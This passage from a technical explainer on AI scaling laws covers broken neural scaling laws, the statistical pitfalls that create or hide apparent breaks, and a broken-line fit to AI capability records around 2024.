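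The early slowdown in loss matters mainly to someone predicting a run's final loss from its first few thousand steps. The small-data plateau matters for new tasks on which models still score at chance. Lee and colleagues note that a flat curve on such a task may mean the model has reached its floor or is about to improve sharply.

Saturation in reinforcement learning is probably the most pressing case, because developers have been scaling up this training so quickly. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in compute between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Their recipe has a steepness of about 2, so going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes only about nine times as much compute. At that steepness, nearly the whole S-curve could fall between two consecutive releases, and a frontier series would then have no points that show its shape.

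## Do broken power laws predict AI scaling curves better than smooth ones?

Few known regime changes in AI produce a sharp corner, so a formula for scaling curves must also allow for gradual bends. The broken neural scaling law, a smoothly broken power law that Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2022, allows for both. On most curves in a benchmark of the time, it predicted results at larger scales better than four smooth formulas did. Its advantage was much smaller in a later rerun, and it cannot predict a sharp break from data that stop well short of the break.

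### The formula

Let x be the quantity that researchers scale up and y the model's error or loss. With n breaks, the law is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

where ∏ᵢ means multiplying together one bracket for each break. The constants are:

- a, the irreducible loss, or the equivalent limit for another measure
- b, the overall height of the curve
- c₀, the exponent of the first segment
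- cᵢ, the change in the exponent at break i
- dᵢ, the breakpoint for break i
- fᵢ, the sharpness constant, which is small for a sharp break and large for a gradual one

With no breaks, this is a power law plus a constant, with three fitted parameters. Each break adds three more. If a curve begins flat at the level of random guessing, c₀ is zero and b is the difference between that level and a.

Letting f shrink to zero recovers the sharp corner of the athletic fits. Take a single break and set a to zero. Below the breakpoint, x/d is less than 1, so raising it to the huge power 1/f makes it vanish. The bracket is then 1, which leaves y = b·x^(−c₀). Above the breakpoint, (x/d)^(1/f) is so large that the 1 beside it no longer matters, and the bracket contributes (x/d)^(−c₁). The law becomes

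y = b·d^(c₁)·x^(−(c₀ + c₁))

which meets the first piece at x = d. On logarithmic axes, the bracket turns into the hinge that segmented regression uses.

For larger f, the slope changes more gradually. The change goes from 10% to 90% complete as x grows by a factor of 81^f, which is 2.4 for f = 0.2 and 81 for f = 1. The table applies this to the earlier example of a broken law, which in the new notation has a = 0, b = 8, c₀ = 0.5, c₁ = −0.25 and d = 100.

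| x | Sharp corner (f near 0) | f = 0.2 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.02 |
| 10 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The three curves differ mainly near the breakpoint, where the most gradual one is 19% above the corner. A researcher therefore needs accurate measurements close to the breakpoint to tell how sharp the break is.

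### The contest of 2022

Caballero and colleagues used a public benchmark of 92 scaling curves, 72 for image classification and 20 for language tasks, with the amount of training data on the horizontal axis. The contest fitted each formula to the points with less data and scored its predictions for the points with more. The score was the root mean squared error in the logarithm of y, so a score of 0.05 means that predictions were typically off by about 5%. This table gives the share of curves on which each formula predicted best:

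| Formula | Image tasks | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 2.78% | 10% |
| Power law plus constant | 4.17% | 5% |
| Shifted power law | 9.72% | 10% |
| S-shaped path from guessing to a floor | 13.89% | 0% |
| Broken neural scaling law | 69.44% | 75% |

The broken power law was the most accurate on 50 of the 72 image curves and 15 of the 20 language curves, but its advantage varied widely. On one ImageNet curve, its typical error was 0.7%, against 3% for the S-shaped function and 13% for a plain power law. On all five curves of language-model loss, a power law plus a constant was accurate to within 0.2%, which left little to gain. On one curve for Caltech101, a smaller set of labelled pictures, the broken law did worse than a plain power law, with an error of about 20% against 8%.

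These results are good evidence that many scaling curves bend in ways a power law plus a constant can't fit, but they don't show that the curves have sharp corners. The comparison left f free, and a broken power law with a large f is a smooth curve. The paper also uses the term "phase transition" for any curve with at least one fitted break, whether or not the cause is known.

### Many constants and few points

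To fit the law, Caballero and colleagues first run a coarse grid search over all its constants, not just the breakpoints. They then use the best combination as the starting point for nonlinear least squares, which adjusts the constants in small steps until the error stops falling.

To choose the number of breaks, they hold out the few points with the largest x from the data available for fitting, fit laws with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keep the number that best predicts the held-out points. They do this instead of using AIC or BIC. They can use the same method to decide whether to discard points before an early sharp break, which are often useless for predicting what comes after it.

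One objection is that the formula can follow any smooth curve if it has enough breaks. Caballero and colleagues reply that their contest scored predictions outside the fitted range, where unnecessary breaks usually make predictions worse, and that a few breaks were often enough. This is a good reason to use the law for forecasting, but weaker evidence that the breaks mark real changes in training, because a curve can forecast well even when its breakpoint matches no event in training.

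The shortage of data is harder to answer. The GPT-3 results covered eight model sizes, and the fit used the seven smaller ones to predict the largest. A one-break law has six constants, so seven points barely determine it. Another test used a model's reading-comprehension scores at only four input lengths, with at least one held out for testing. If all six constants were free, infinitely many curves would fit the remaining points exactly, so a good prediction of a held-out score would be weak evidence for the law.

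The paper warns that a small sample may not be enough to fit the law accurately. Results vary more between repeated runs when model size is on the horizontal axis, and for many tasks seven sizes were not enough. More points take more compute, so the paper predicts that large companies will forecast better than universities. The law also gives no estimates of uncertainty, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) noted when it used the one-break version as a baseline for predicting test accuracy from loss.

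### Four-digit addition

To test how far ahead the law can predict, Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add four-digit numbers. They varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008. Because the results depend on the network's random starting state, they averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size. Error fell slowly at first, then much faster after a sharp break at around 415 examples.

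The law predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, 73% more than at the break.

Noise was part of the problem, so they removed it by calculating exact points from the fitted law and fitting the law again to those points alone. This is equivalent to averaging infinitely many training runs on a task that follows the formula perfectly. Even so, the fit needed points up to about 415 examples, almost exactly at the break.

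The formula explains why. Before the break, the bracket differs from 1 by a tiny amount, and this difference is the only advance sign of the break. Suppose that the exponent will rise by 1 at the breakpoint and that researchers have only reached half that value of x. If results from single runs typically vary by 10%, they can calculate how many runs they would have to average before the noise became as small as the advance sign:

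| Sharpness f | Effect of the coming break on y | Runs to average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | about 260 |
| 0.05 | 0.000005% | over 4 trillion |

These hand calculations are optimistic, because an analyst would also have to estimate the break's position, size and sharpness from that one small effect. For the sharpest break in the table, the effect reaches 0.6% only when x is 90% of the way to the breakpoint.

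Fitting a broken power law can confirm a break that the data have already passed, but it can't predict a sharp one ahead. Any forecast from the fit assumes that no further sharp break lies between the last data point and the date or scale being forecast. A gradual break could in principle be detected early, because it starts to bend the curve long before the breakpoint, but this would take many repeated runs, which a frontier series can't provide.

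Even after a curve has passed a break, the points from before it sometimes help with prediction. In some of the paper's other tests, only one fitted point lay beyond the last break. A single point can't determine a slope, so the fit had to use the earlier ones too.

### A rerun, and forecasts with uncertainty

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with the same benchmark and three further collections of curves. They obtained the code for the broken law from its authors, but it did not specify how to choose the number of breaks, and they got no reply when they asked for clarification. So they tried four versions of the procedure. Depending on the version, average error ranged from 0.041 to 0.058 on the image curves and from 0.038 to 0.099 on curves with double descent.

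The table gives average prediction errors for the version they used in their main comparison. The last column is their own method.

| Curves | Plain power law | Power law plus constant | S-shaped path | Broken law | Prior-data fitted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 for image tasks | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| 44 for language tasks | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| 192 for language model training | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.027 |
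| 16 with double descent | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

In the rerun, the broken law barely beat the S-shaped path on the image curves, though in 2022 it had won on five times as many of the same curves. Counting wins ignores occasional large errors, which explains part of the difference, but the broken law's fits also got worse. The original paper's errors on the 18 ImageNet curves average 0.006 for the broken law and 0.016 for the S-shaped path. In the rerun, the S-shaped path again scored 0.016, but the broken law scored 0.012, twice its original error. The law's success evidently depends on fitting choices that other researchers could not reproduce from the published description.

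The broken law did worst on language model training curves, where even a plain power law predicted better. Its clearest success was on double descent, because none of the other three formulas can fall, rise and fall again. Its extra flexibility seems to help when a curve has a large bend and to hurt when the bend is small or the data are noisy.

Lee and colleagues wanted a method that could use breaks without having to commit to a number of them. Their prior-data fitted network is a transformer that learns to extrapolate from artificial examples:

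1. Generate 1.6 million artificial scaling curves. Some fall smoothly, some have one to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again.
2. Add noise to each curve and hide its later part.
3. Train the network to predict the hidden part from the visible part.
4. Give the trained network a real curve. For each larger x, it returns a probability for every range of possible values of y.

The method is Bayesian because the artificial curves act as a prior, a set of assumptions about which shapes are plausible before seeing real data. If a real curve bends slightly, it could resemble both smooth and broken artificial curves, and the network's forecast then reflects both possibilities.

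The network had the lowest average error on all four collections. On three of them, its uncertainty estimates also matched its actual errors better than those of the other Bayesian methods tested. However, Lee and colleagues adjusted the artificial curves by eye to resemble real ones. If those real curves included the test data, the results would look somewhat better than they should.

They also trained the network on artificial curves with and without breaks, which tests the value of breaks more directly than comparing formulas does. Allowing breaks in falling curves lowered the error from 0.038 to 0.032 on image tasks and from 0.032 to 0.027 on language model training, but the error on the language tasks stayed at 0.015. Adding artificial curves that rise in the middle then raised the error on the language tasks to 0.019, probably because those tasks' scaling curves are simple and the extra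 shapes misled the network.

The network can't predict sharp breaks either, and Lee and colleagues designed it with this in mind. When an artificial curve had only falling segments, they hid only points after the last break, because they considered future breaks in such curves too unpredictable to guess. The network therefore learns to extend the latest trend.

### Adding two power laws together

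The sum that Ferbach and colleagues fitted to language models is a simpler way to allow for a bend:

L = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

where C is compute and f is now an ordinary exponent. Their main comparison with a single power law plus a constant looks like a clear win for the sum. For the standard training method, AdamW, the share of variation explained (R²) rose from 0.9971 to 0.99996.

The advantage disappeared under a different measure of compute. The usual estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, but researchers disagree over whether to count embeddings, the parameters that translate between tokens and the network's internal numbers. Embeddings are about 85% of the parameters in the smallest model and 10% in the largest, so counting them shifts the small models much further right on the graph.

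| Parameters counted | R² of single power law | R² of two power laws |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9971 | 0.99996 |
| All except embeddings | 0.9998 | 0.99977 |

When compute is counted without embeddings, one power law fits the same training runs as well as a sum of two, so much of the extra bend in the first comparison comes from how the researchers counted compute. The sum's R² is slightly lower, probably because of the fitting procedure, since a sum can always match a single law by setting one term to zero. Neither comparison tests prediction, because R² measures how closely a curve follows the points used to fit it.

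The sum is a special case of the broken neural scaling law in which the analyst can't choose the sharpness separately. Its sharpness constant is 1 divided by the difference between the two exponents, so a small change in slope is always gradual. For AdamW, the exponents are 0.211 and 0.030. By the 81^f rule, compute would have to grow by a factor of more than ten billion for the slope to make most of its change, but the training runs cover a factor of only a few thousand. Within that range, the curve bends gradually, without a corner, as its fitted slope drifts from about 0.066 to 0.040, measured after subtracting the constant.

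Even so, the choice between the two formulas affects forecasts. With all parameters counted, the irreducible loss is 1.04 under the single law and 0.11 under the sum. For a run with 1,000 times the compute of the largest one, the published constants give losses of about 1.92 and 2.00. The single law's exponent also varies from 0.048 to 0.074, depending on how high an irreducible loss the analyst allows.

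Ferbach and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether better training methods change the exponents. Across the five methods they compared, the steeper exponent ranged from 0.211 to 0.218 and the shallower one from 0.029 to 0.030. Better methods therefore seem to lower the whole curve without making it steeper. This conclusion doesn't depend on the break being real.

### Several inputs at once

A curve plotted against compute alone hides how developers divided that compute between a larger model and more data. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which fits a one-break law to models that predict a robot's surroundings, points out that such a curve assumes the division doesn't matter. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the broken law to several inputs. For model size N and data D, the central part of their formula with one break is

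b·N^(−p)·D^(−q)·[1 + (N^r·D^s/d)^(1/f)]^(−f)

The exponents are p and q before the break, and p + r and q + s after it. The break occurs wherever N^r·D^s equals d, so it is a line across the plane of possible training runs instead of a single point. For example, if r and s are equal and opposite, the break comes at a fixed ratio of data to model size. The full formula adds terms for performance limits, overfitting, and settings such as too high a learning rate.

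The comparison included the usual extension of a single power law, a + b₁·N^(−c₁) + b₂·D^(−c₂), and a version that allows for repeated data. The unified law gave the best predictions on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, and neither of the two simpler formulas was best on any task. For the loss of the Chinchilla language models, the unified law's typical error was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the sum of single power laws. The simpler formulas were at a disadvantage on image tasks because they have no upper limit, while an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

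Breaks alone don't explain these wins. Caballero, Jaini and their co-authors also tested reduced versions of the unified law. Given enough breaks, these versions can follow any curve that the full law can. On ImageNet, with three inputs varying, the version with only the central part of the formula had an error of 0.046, compared with 0.017 for the full law. Building in what researchers already know, such as that curves have floors and ceilings, improved the forecasts considerably.

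They also report that a sum of power-law terms, with no separate sharpness constant, seems to describe the transition whenever a curve enters or leaves a flat stretch or changes direction. If so, several common bends, including the approach to an irreducible loss, need no adjustable sharpness, which is notable coming from the main proponents of broken scaling laws. But a sum of positive terms can only make a falling curve flatter or turn it upwards. A curve that starts to fall more steeply, as in four-digit addition, needs something else, such as a break with its own sharpness constant or a term for the ceiling at the start.

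The choice of models to train can affect whether a break appears. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) examined networks that predict the optical properties of materials. For networks with about a million parameters, error followed a single power law as data grew, apparently because the model size suited the amount of data. Across the full range of model sizes, a better fit combined a smoothly broken power law in the amount of data with a levelling-off as models grew.

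The unified law has the same limit on prediction as the original. One test used sparse parity, where a network has to learn whether the number of ones in four particular positions of a 40-digit binary string is odd or even. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, but the law accurately extrapolated the later improvement from averages of more than 100 runs. In a repeat of the test with noiseless simulated data, however, the fit still needed points close to each break to predict beyond it.

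With several inputs, researchers may at least be able to reach a break with less compute. If the break is a line, they could train small models that cross it at one end and use the fit to estimate where large models will cross it. This would work only if the break follows the same formula at sizes nobody has trained.

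## What makes a break appear in a scaling curve when nothing changed?

The scaling curve that Ferbach and colleagues measured bent when parameters were counted differently, although the training runs were the same. A curve can also bend if researchers leave out the irreducible loss, tune small models badly, or give no credit for partly correct answers. In all these cases, a segmented regression can find a break even though the models improve in the same way at every scale.

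### The loss floor

Suppose a single law holds throughout:

L = E + A·x^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, or floor, and A·x^(−α) is the reducible part, which scaling can remove. Differentiating gives dL/dx = −α·A·x^(−α−1). Multiplying by x/L turns this into the slope on logarithmic axes:

slope = −α·A·x^(−α)/L = −α·(L − E)/L

The slope is therefore −α times the share of the loss that is still reducible. When the reducible part equals E, that share is 1/2 and the slope is −α/2. When the reducible part is a tenth of E, the share is 1/11 and the slope is −α/11. The table shows this for E = 1, A = 10 and α = 0.5.

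| x | Reducible part | Loss | Exponent at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 11.00 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 4.16 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.32 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.05 |

Two straight lines fit this curve far better than one. For nine noiseless points spaced evenly along the logarithmic axis, the best single line has a typical error of about 22%, and the best broken line removes 96% of the squared error. That improves the likelihood term by about 29 points, when AIC requires only 4. With enough points, Davies's test would also find a highly significant change in slope. But the broken line has two equally good breakpoints, near x = 70 and x = 140, and the curve has no regime change at either.

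The fair comparison for the broken line is a power law plus a constant. It fits these points exactly with three parameters, while the broken line uses four and still doesn't fit them exactly.

### Why a floor and a break are hard to separate

The same law can be written without a floor:

E + A·x^(−α) = A·x^(−α)·[1 + (x/d)^α], where d = (A/E)^(1/α)

The right-hand side is a broken neural scaling law with one break at d (100 in the example), a flat second segment and no irreducible loss. Two analysts could therefore describe the same curve differently, one reporting a floor of 1 and no break, and the other a break at 100 and no floor.

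Subtracting an estimated floor before plotting doesn't solve the problem, because a small error in the estimate bends the curve again. At x = 10,000 in the example, the loss is 1.10. An analyst who subtracts 0.9 instead of 1 is left with 0.20, and the exponent there appears to be 0.25 instead of 0.5. Subtracting 1.05 leaves 0.05, and the exponent appears to be 1. At x = 1, the same errors change the exponent by only about 1%, so as x grows, the first error looks like a slowdown and the second like an acceleration.

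Errors of this size are realistic. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 training runs from a published graph and refitted the best-known scaling law for language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The original fit, by Hoffmann and colleagues, had a floor of 1.693 and a data exponent β of 0.285. The new fit has a floor of 1.817 and a β of 0.366. The higher floor and the steeper slope nearly cancel within the range of the data. For an unlimited model size, the two formulas give losses of 2.275 and 2.276 at 10 billion tokens, but 1.77 and 1.85 at 10 trillion.

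The original estimate was off because the fitting program stopped too early. It averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and the smaller value triggered the stopping rule. The early stop also made the confidence interval too narrow. An interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

A better program wouldn't remove all the ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) developed a search method that finds every set of constants that fits nearly as well as the best one. These sets form a long, curved region in which the floor, the height and the exponent all change together. In one artificial data set, two fits within 1% of the best possible score gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 75 at 300 times the scale of the data. For four real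 sets of training runs, fits at least as good as the one the standard procedure returned gave compute estimates that differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because the standard procedure had not found the best fit.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found the same weakness by fitting the law repeatedly, each time to a fresh sample of 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The fitted laws agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. Lourie and colleagues conclude that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the curve has begun to level off.

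One remedy is to estimate a single floor from several curves, as Ferbach and colleagues did for their training methods, which all used the same text. But assuming a shared floor can decide the result. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers in a stable range. The design that did worse in the experiments appeared to overtake the other at larger scales when each had its own floor, but never when they shared one. If a break also appears or vanishes with the choice of floor, an analyst needs runs closer to the floor before reporting it.

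### Counting parameters and training small models

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported that the best model size for a given amount of compute grows as compute to the power 0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found a power of 0.50. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 5.4 times larger and trained on 1.9 times as much data under the earlier result, while both would increase by 3.2 times under the later one. Kaplan's models were mostly smaller, so someone who plotted both results together might have concluded that scaling works differently above a certain size.

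Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to counting. Kaplan and colleagues left out embeddings, which weigh most heavily in small models. Pearce and Song estimated that a model with N other parameters has about N + 47,491·N^(1/3) in total. They then took a law in which the best total size grows with an exponent of 0.51 at every scale, and rewrote it in terms of N. These values, calculated by hand from their formula, show what happens to the exponent:

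| Parameters without embeddings | Embeddings as a share of the total | Exponent at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 99% | 0.78 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

A segmented regression would find a large break somewhere between a million and a billion parameters, although the underlying law has none. Pearce and Song fitted one power law to simulated models in Kaplan's size range and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

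The floor explains part of a second disagreement, about how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a plain power law and got an exponent of 0.057. Hoffmann and colleagues' law includes a floor and has an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178, depending on whose constants one uses. Pearce and Song simulated small models from that law, left out embeddings and fitted a curve without a floor. The exponent fell to between 0.066 and 0.069.

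Pearce and Song recommend always counting total parameters, but for Ferbach and colleagues, leaving out embeddings made the curve straight, so neither convention is reliable in every case. Replotting the same runs both ways requires no new training, and a break that appears in only one plot probably comes from how the parameters were counted.

Training settings can bend a curve too. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's approach and then changed it step by step, using more than 900 training runs in all. These are their exponents for the best model size, from training on a large collection of web text:

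| Set-up | Exponent | R² of the power law |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Also counts the compute used by the last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shortens the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also fits the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tunes the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first obtained 0.88 and then corrected for batch size, the amount of text per training step. Each set-up gave an almost perfectly straight line, so a high R² doesn't show that the training was sound.

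Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best complete training run for some small models. Porian and colleagues found that shortening it and tuning the optimizer lowered the loss considerably for small models but only marginally for large ones. Without those corrections, the loss curve starts too high and falls too steeply, then becomes shallower as models get larger and these problems affect the loss less. An analyst could easily mistake this change in slope for a regime change.

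Small models also need far more tuning than large ones. Lourie and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share was 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for those with 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings at each size therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good setting for the small model and a 73% chance for the large model. In their experiments, no scaling law was visible with four settings per size, and it took 256 to get an accurate one.

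They also found that the way of counting parameters made little difference to the fit. Their result may differ from Pearce and Song's because they were predicting loss across a narrow range of sizes, whereas Pearce and Song were estimating how the best model size grows with compute. The practical test for a suspected break near the small end of a curve is to tune the small models much more thoroughly and see whether the break moves.

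A further trap comes from training every model on the same number of tokens per parameter. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that such runs can hardly separate the effect of model size from that of data. If D = k·N and the two exponents are equal, the law of Hoffmann and colleagues reduces to

L = E + (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α)

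and the runs determine only the sum in brackets. With an exponent of 0.35 and 20 tokens per parameter, A = 400 and B = 1,000 give practically the same losses as A = 600 and B = 429. At 200 tokens per parameter, a model with a billion parameters would have a loss 0.08 higher under the latter pair. A developer who switched to the higher ratio could miss the forecast by that much and suspect a regime change. Kricheli and colleagues tested the remedy, which is to vary the ratio more freely, on models with 5 to 77 million parameters. The varied designs predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of comparisons.

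### Scoring answers as right or wrong

Some of the most striking breaks appear when researchers plot test scores instead of loss. They call an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted the abrupt change from the small models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often creates the jump.

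Suppose a model's loss per token is ℓ, so it gets each token right with probability e^(−ℓ). If an answer has five tokens and scores a point only when all five are right, its expected score is about e^(−5ℓ), assuming independent errors. Suppose also that ℓ is 1 at 100 million parameters and follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5.

| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
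|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.16 | 4% | 0.00001% | 4.8 |
| 100 million | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 1 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 100 billion | 0.03 | 97% | 85% | 0.2 |

The all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then climbs steeply, even though the loss follows one power law throughout. Taking −ln of that score gives 5ℓ, which, like the loss, is a straight line on logarithmic axes. But this only works if the test is large enough to measure very low scores. With 1,000 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score exactly zero, which has no logarithm.

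Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. The jumps turned into gradual improvement when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. They also kept the original score but added more test questions, and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct.

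Critics have questioned whether counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724. Only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task the token-based score was only weakly related to the share of exact matches. A smooth curve for the token-based score would then be little help in forecasting the share of exact matches, which is the score people care about.

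Some jumps also persist under gentler scoring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already reported jumps on three text-generation tasks even with partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted results on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval, against the loss from pre-training, the main phase of training on general text. Performance began to improve only once that loss fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This is good evidence that the curve really bends, though not that it bends sharply. Scoring probably explains many of the reported jumps, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue, but it doesn't explain all of them.

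### Chance differences between training runs

Most scaling curves use one training run per model size, which can produce a jump whatever score is used. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition and counting, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting state and the order of its data. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned the task and those that had not. The share that had learned it rose gradually with size.

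In an invented example, successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many runs rises steadily from about 14% to 82%. But a researcher who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes.

The split also occurred in language models. Zhao and colleagues took a model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its last layers in 80 different ways, and continued training each version on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. Some versions scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others did at least as well as guessing. The same split appeared in the loss, which is a continuous score. A model three times as large learned the format every time. Resetting a few layers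 takes less compute than training 80 models from scratch but only approximates it, so the variation between full training runs could be larger or smaller.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a cause of such differences in language models trained from scratch, using five model sizes with ten seeds each. Abilities such as repeating an earlier sequence appeared suddenly during training, at a different step for each seed, and never appeared in some of the smaller models. Each jump coincided with the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a checkpoint from just before the jump, the model could do most of the task. A regime change within one run can therefore be real even when the model size at which the scaling curve jumps is mostly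 due to chance.

Noise and changes of direction are also common in test scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%) as pre-training loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, changed direction, showed no trend, were very noisy or jumped. The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. Repeating the runs with several seeds and a second test format would show whether a jump comes from the models or from the setup of one experiment. Plotting the share of successful runs separately from their average score also helps.

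### Real breaks that a smooth curve hides

The opposite error is to fit a smooth curve flexible enough to hide a real break. With only a few runs, even a power law plus a constant can do this, as it did in the opening example, where it matched a broken power law at three points. The analyst would then mistake a break that slows improvement for an approaching limit.

An acceleration is harder to hide this way because a positive constant can only flatten the curve. If the true curve steepens, the estimated constant drops to zero and the last few points fall below the fitted line.

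A quadratic on logarithmic axes can bend either way, and it hides a break better. Suppose the exponent changes by Δ in the middle of the data, which cover a factor of R in x. A short calculation shows that the best quadratic misses the corner by a relative error of about

3·Δ·ln(R)/64

If the exponent changes by 0.25 and the data span a factor of 10,000, the quadratic misses the corner by 11%, which is easy to see. If the data span a factor of 1,000, the miss is 1.6% for a change of 0.05 and 0.3% for a change of 0.01. The residuals also form a pattern. If the curve becomes shallower at the break, the points lie below the quadratic at the corner and at both ends, and above it in between. Random noise of about 1% would hide the smallest of these breaks unless the researcher averaged many runs near the corner.

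Averaging over seeds can hide a regime change. In the addition experiments, no model with one or two layers could add numbers longer than those it had trained on, but some models with three layers could. Zhao and colleagues identify three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. The average score rose much more gradually than the typical score of a single run, which jumped only at a larger size. They had to look at the whole spread of results at each size to find the capacity limit.

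Patterns in residuals show that a formula fits badly but don't identify the cause. Besiroglu and colleagues plotted the residuals of the published Hoffmann formula and found that they were not centred on zero. Most of the visible misfit came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. A breakpoint added to repair that misfit would mostly have been modelling a rounding error. With the unrounded constants, the residuals looked almost as good as those of their new fit, though a likelihood ratio test still strongly favoured the new fit.

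Held-out runs are a stricter check if they lie beyond the fitted range. Lourie and colleagues fitted their laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, compared methods on models with 67 and 134 million, and kept those with 268 million for the final test. If a law mispredicts the largest models, a researcher can attribute the error to a regime change only if those models were tuned as well as the smaller ones and trained with the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

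## Did AI progress change pace in 2024, and was the change a break?

Record AI scores have risen faster since 2024 than before on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Analysts who fitted broken lines put the change in April or October 2024, depending on the measure and the analyst. The evidence that the change was abrupt is much weaker than the evidence that progress sped up. Smooth accelerating curves fit the ECI records almost as well as a broken line does, and the record set in November 2026 is closer to one of those curves than to the broken line.

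### The broken fit to the ECI

Epoch AI used the 17 records set between December 2021 and November 2025. To reach back that far, it relaxed the index's usual rules, which exclude models from before 2023 and models with fewer than four benchmark scores. It then fitted two joined lines to the records, using a grid search over 5,000 candidate breakpoint dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the record dates to find the best fit.

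The 90% intervals below come from repeating the whole procedure on random resamples of the data.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

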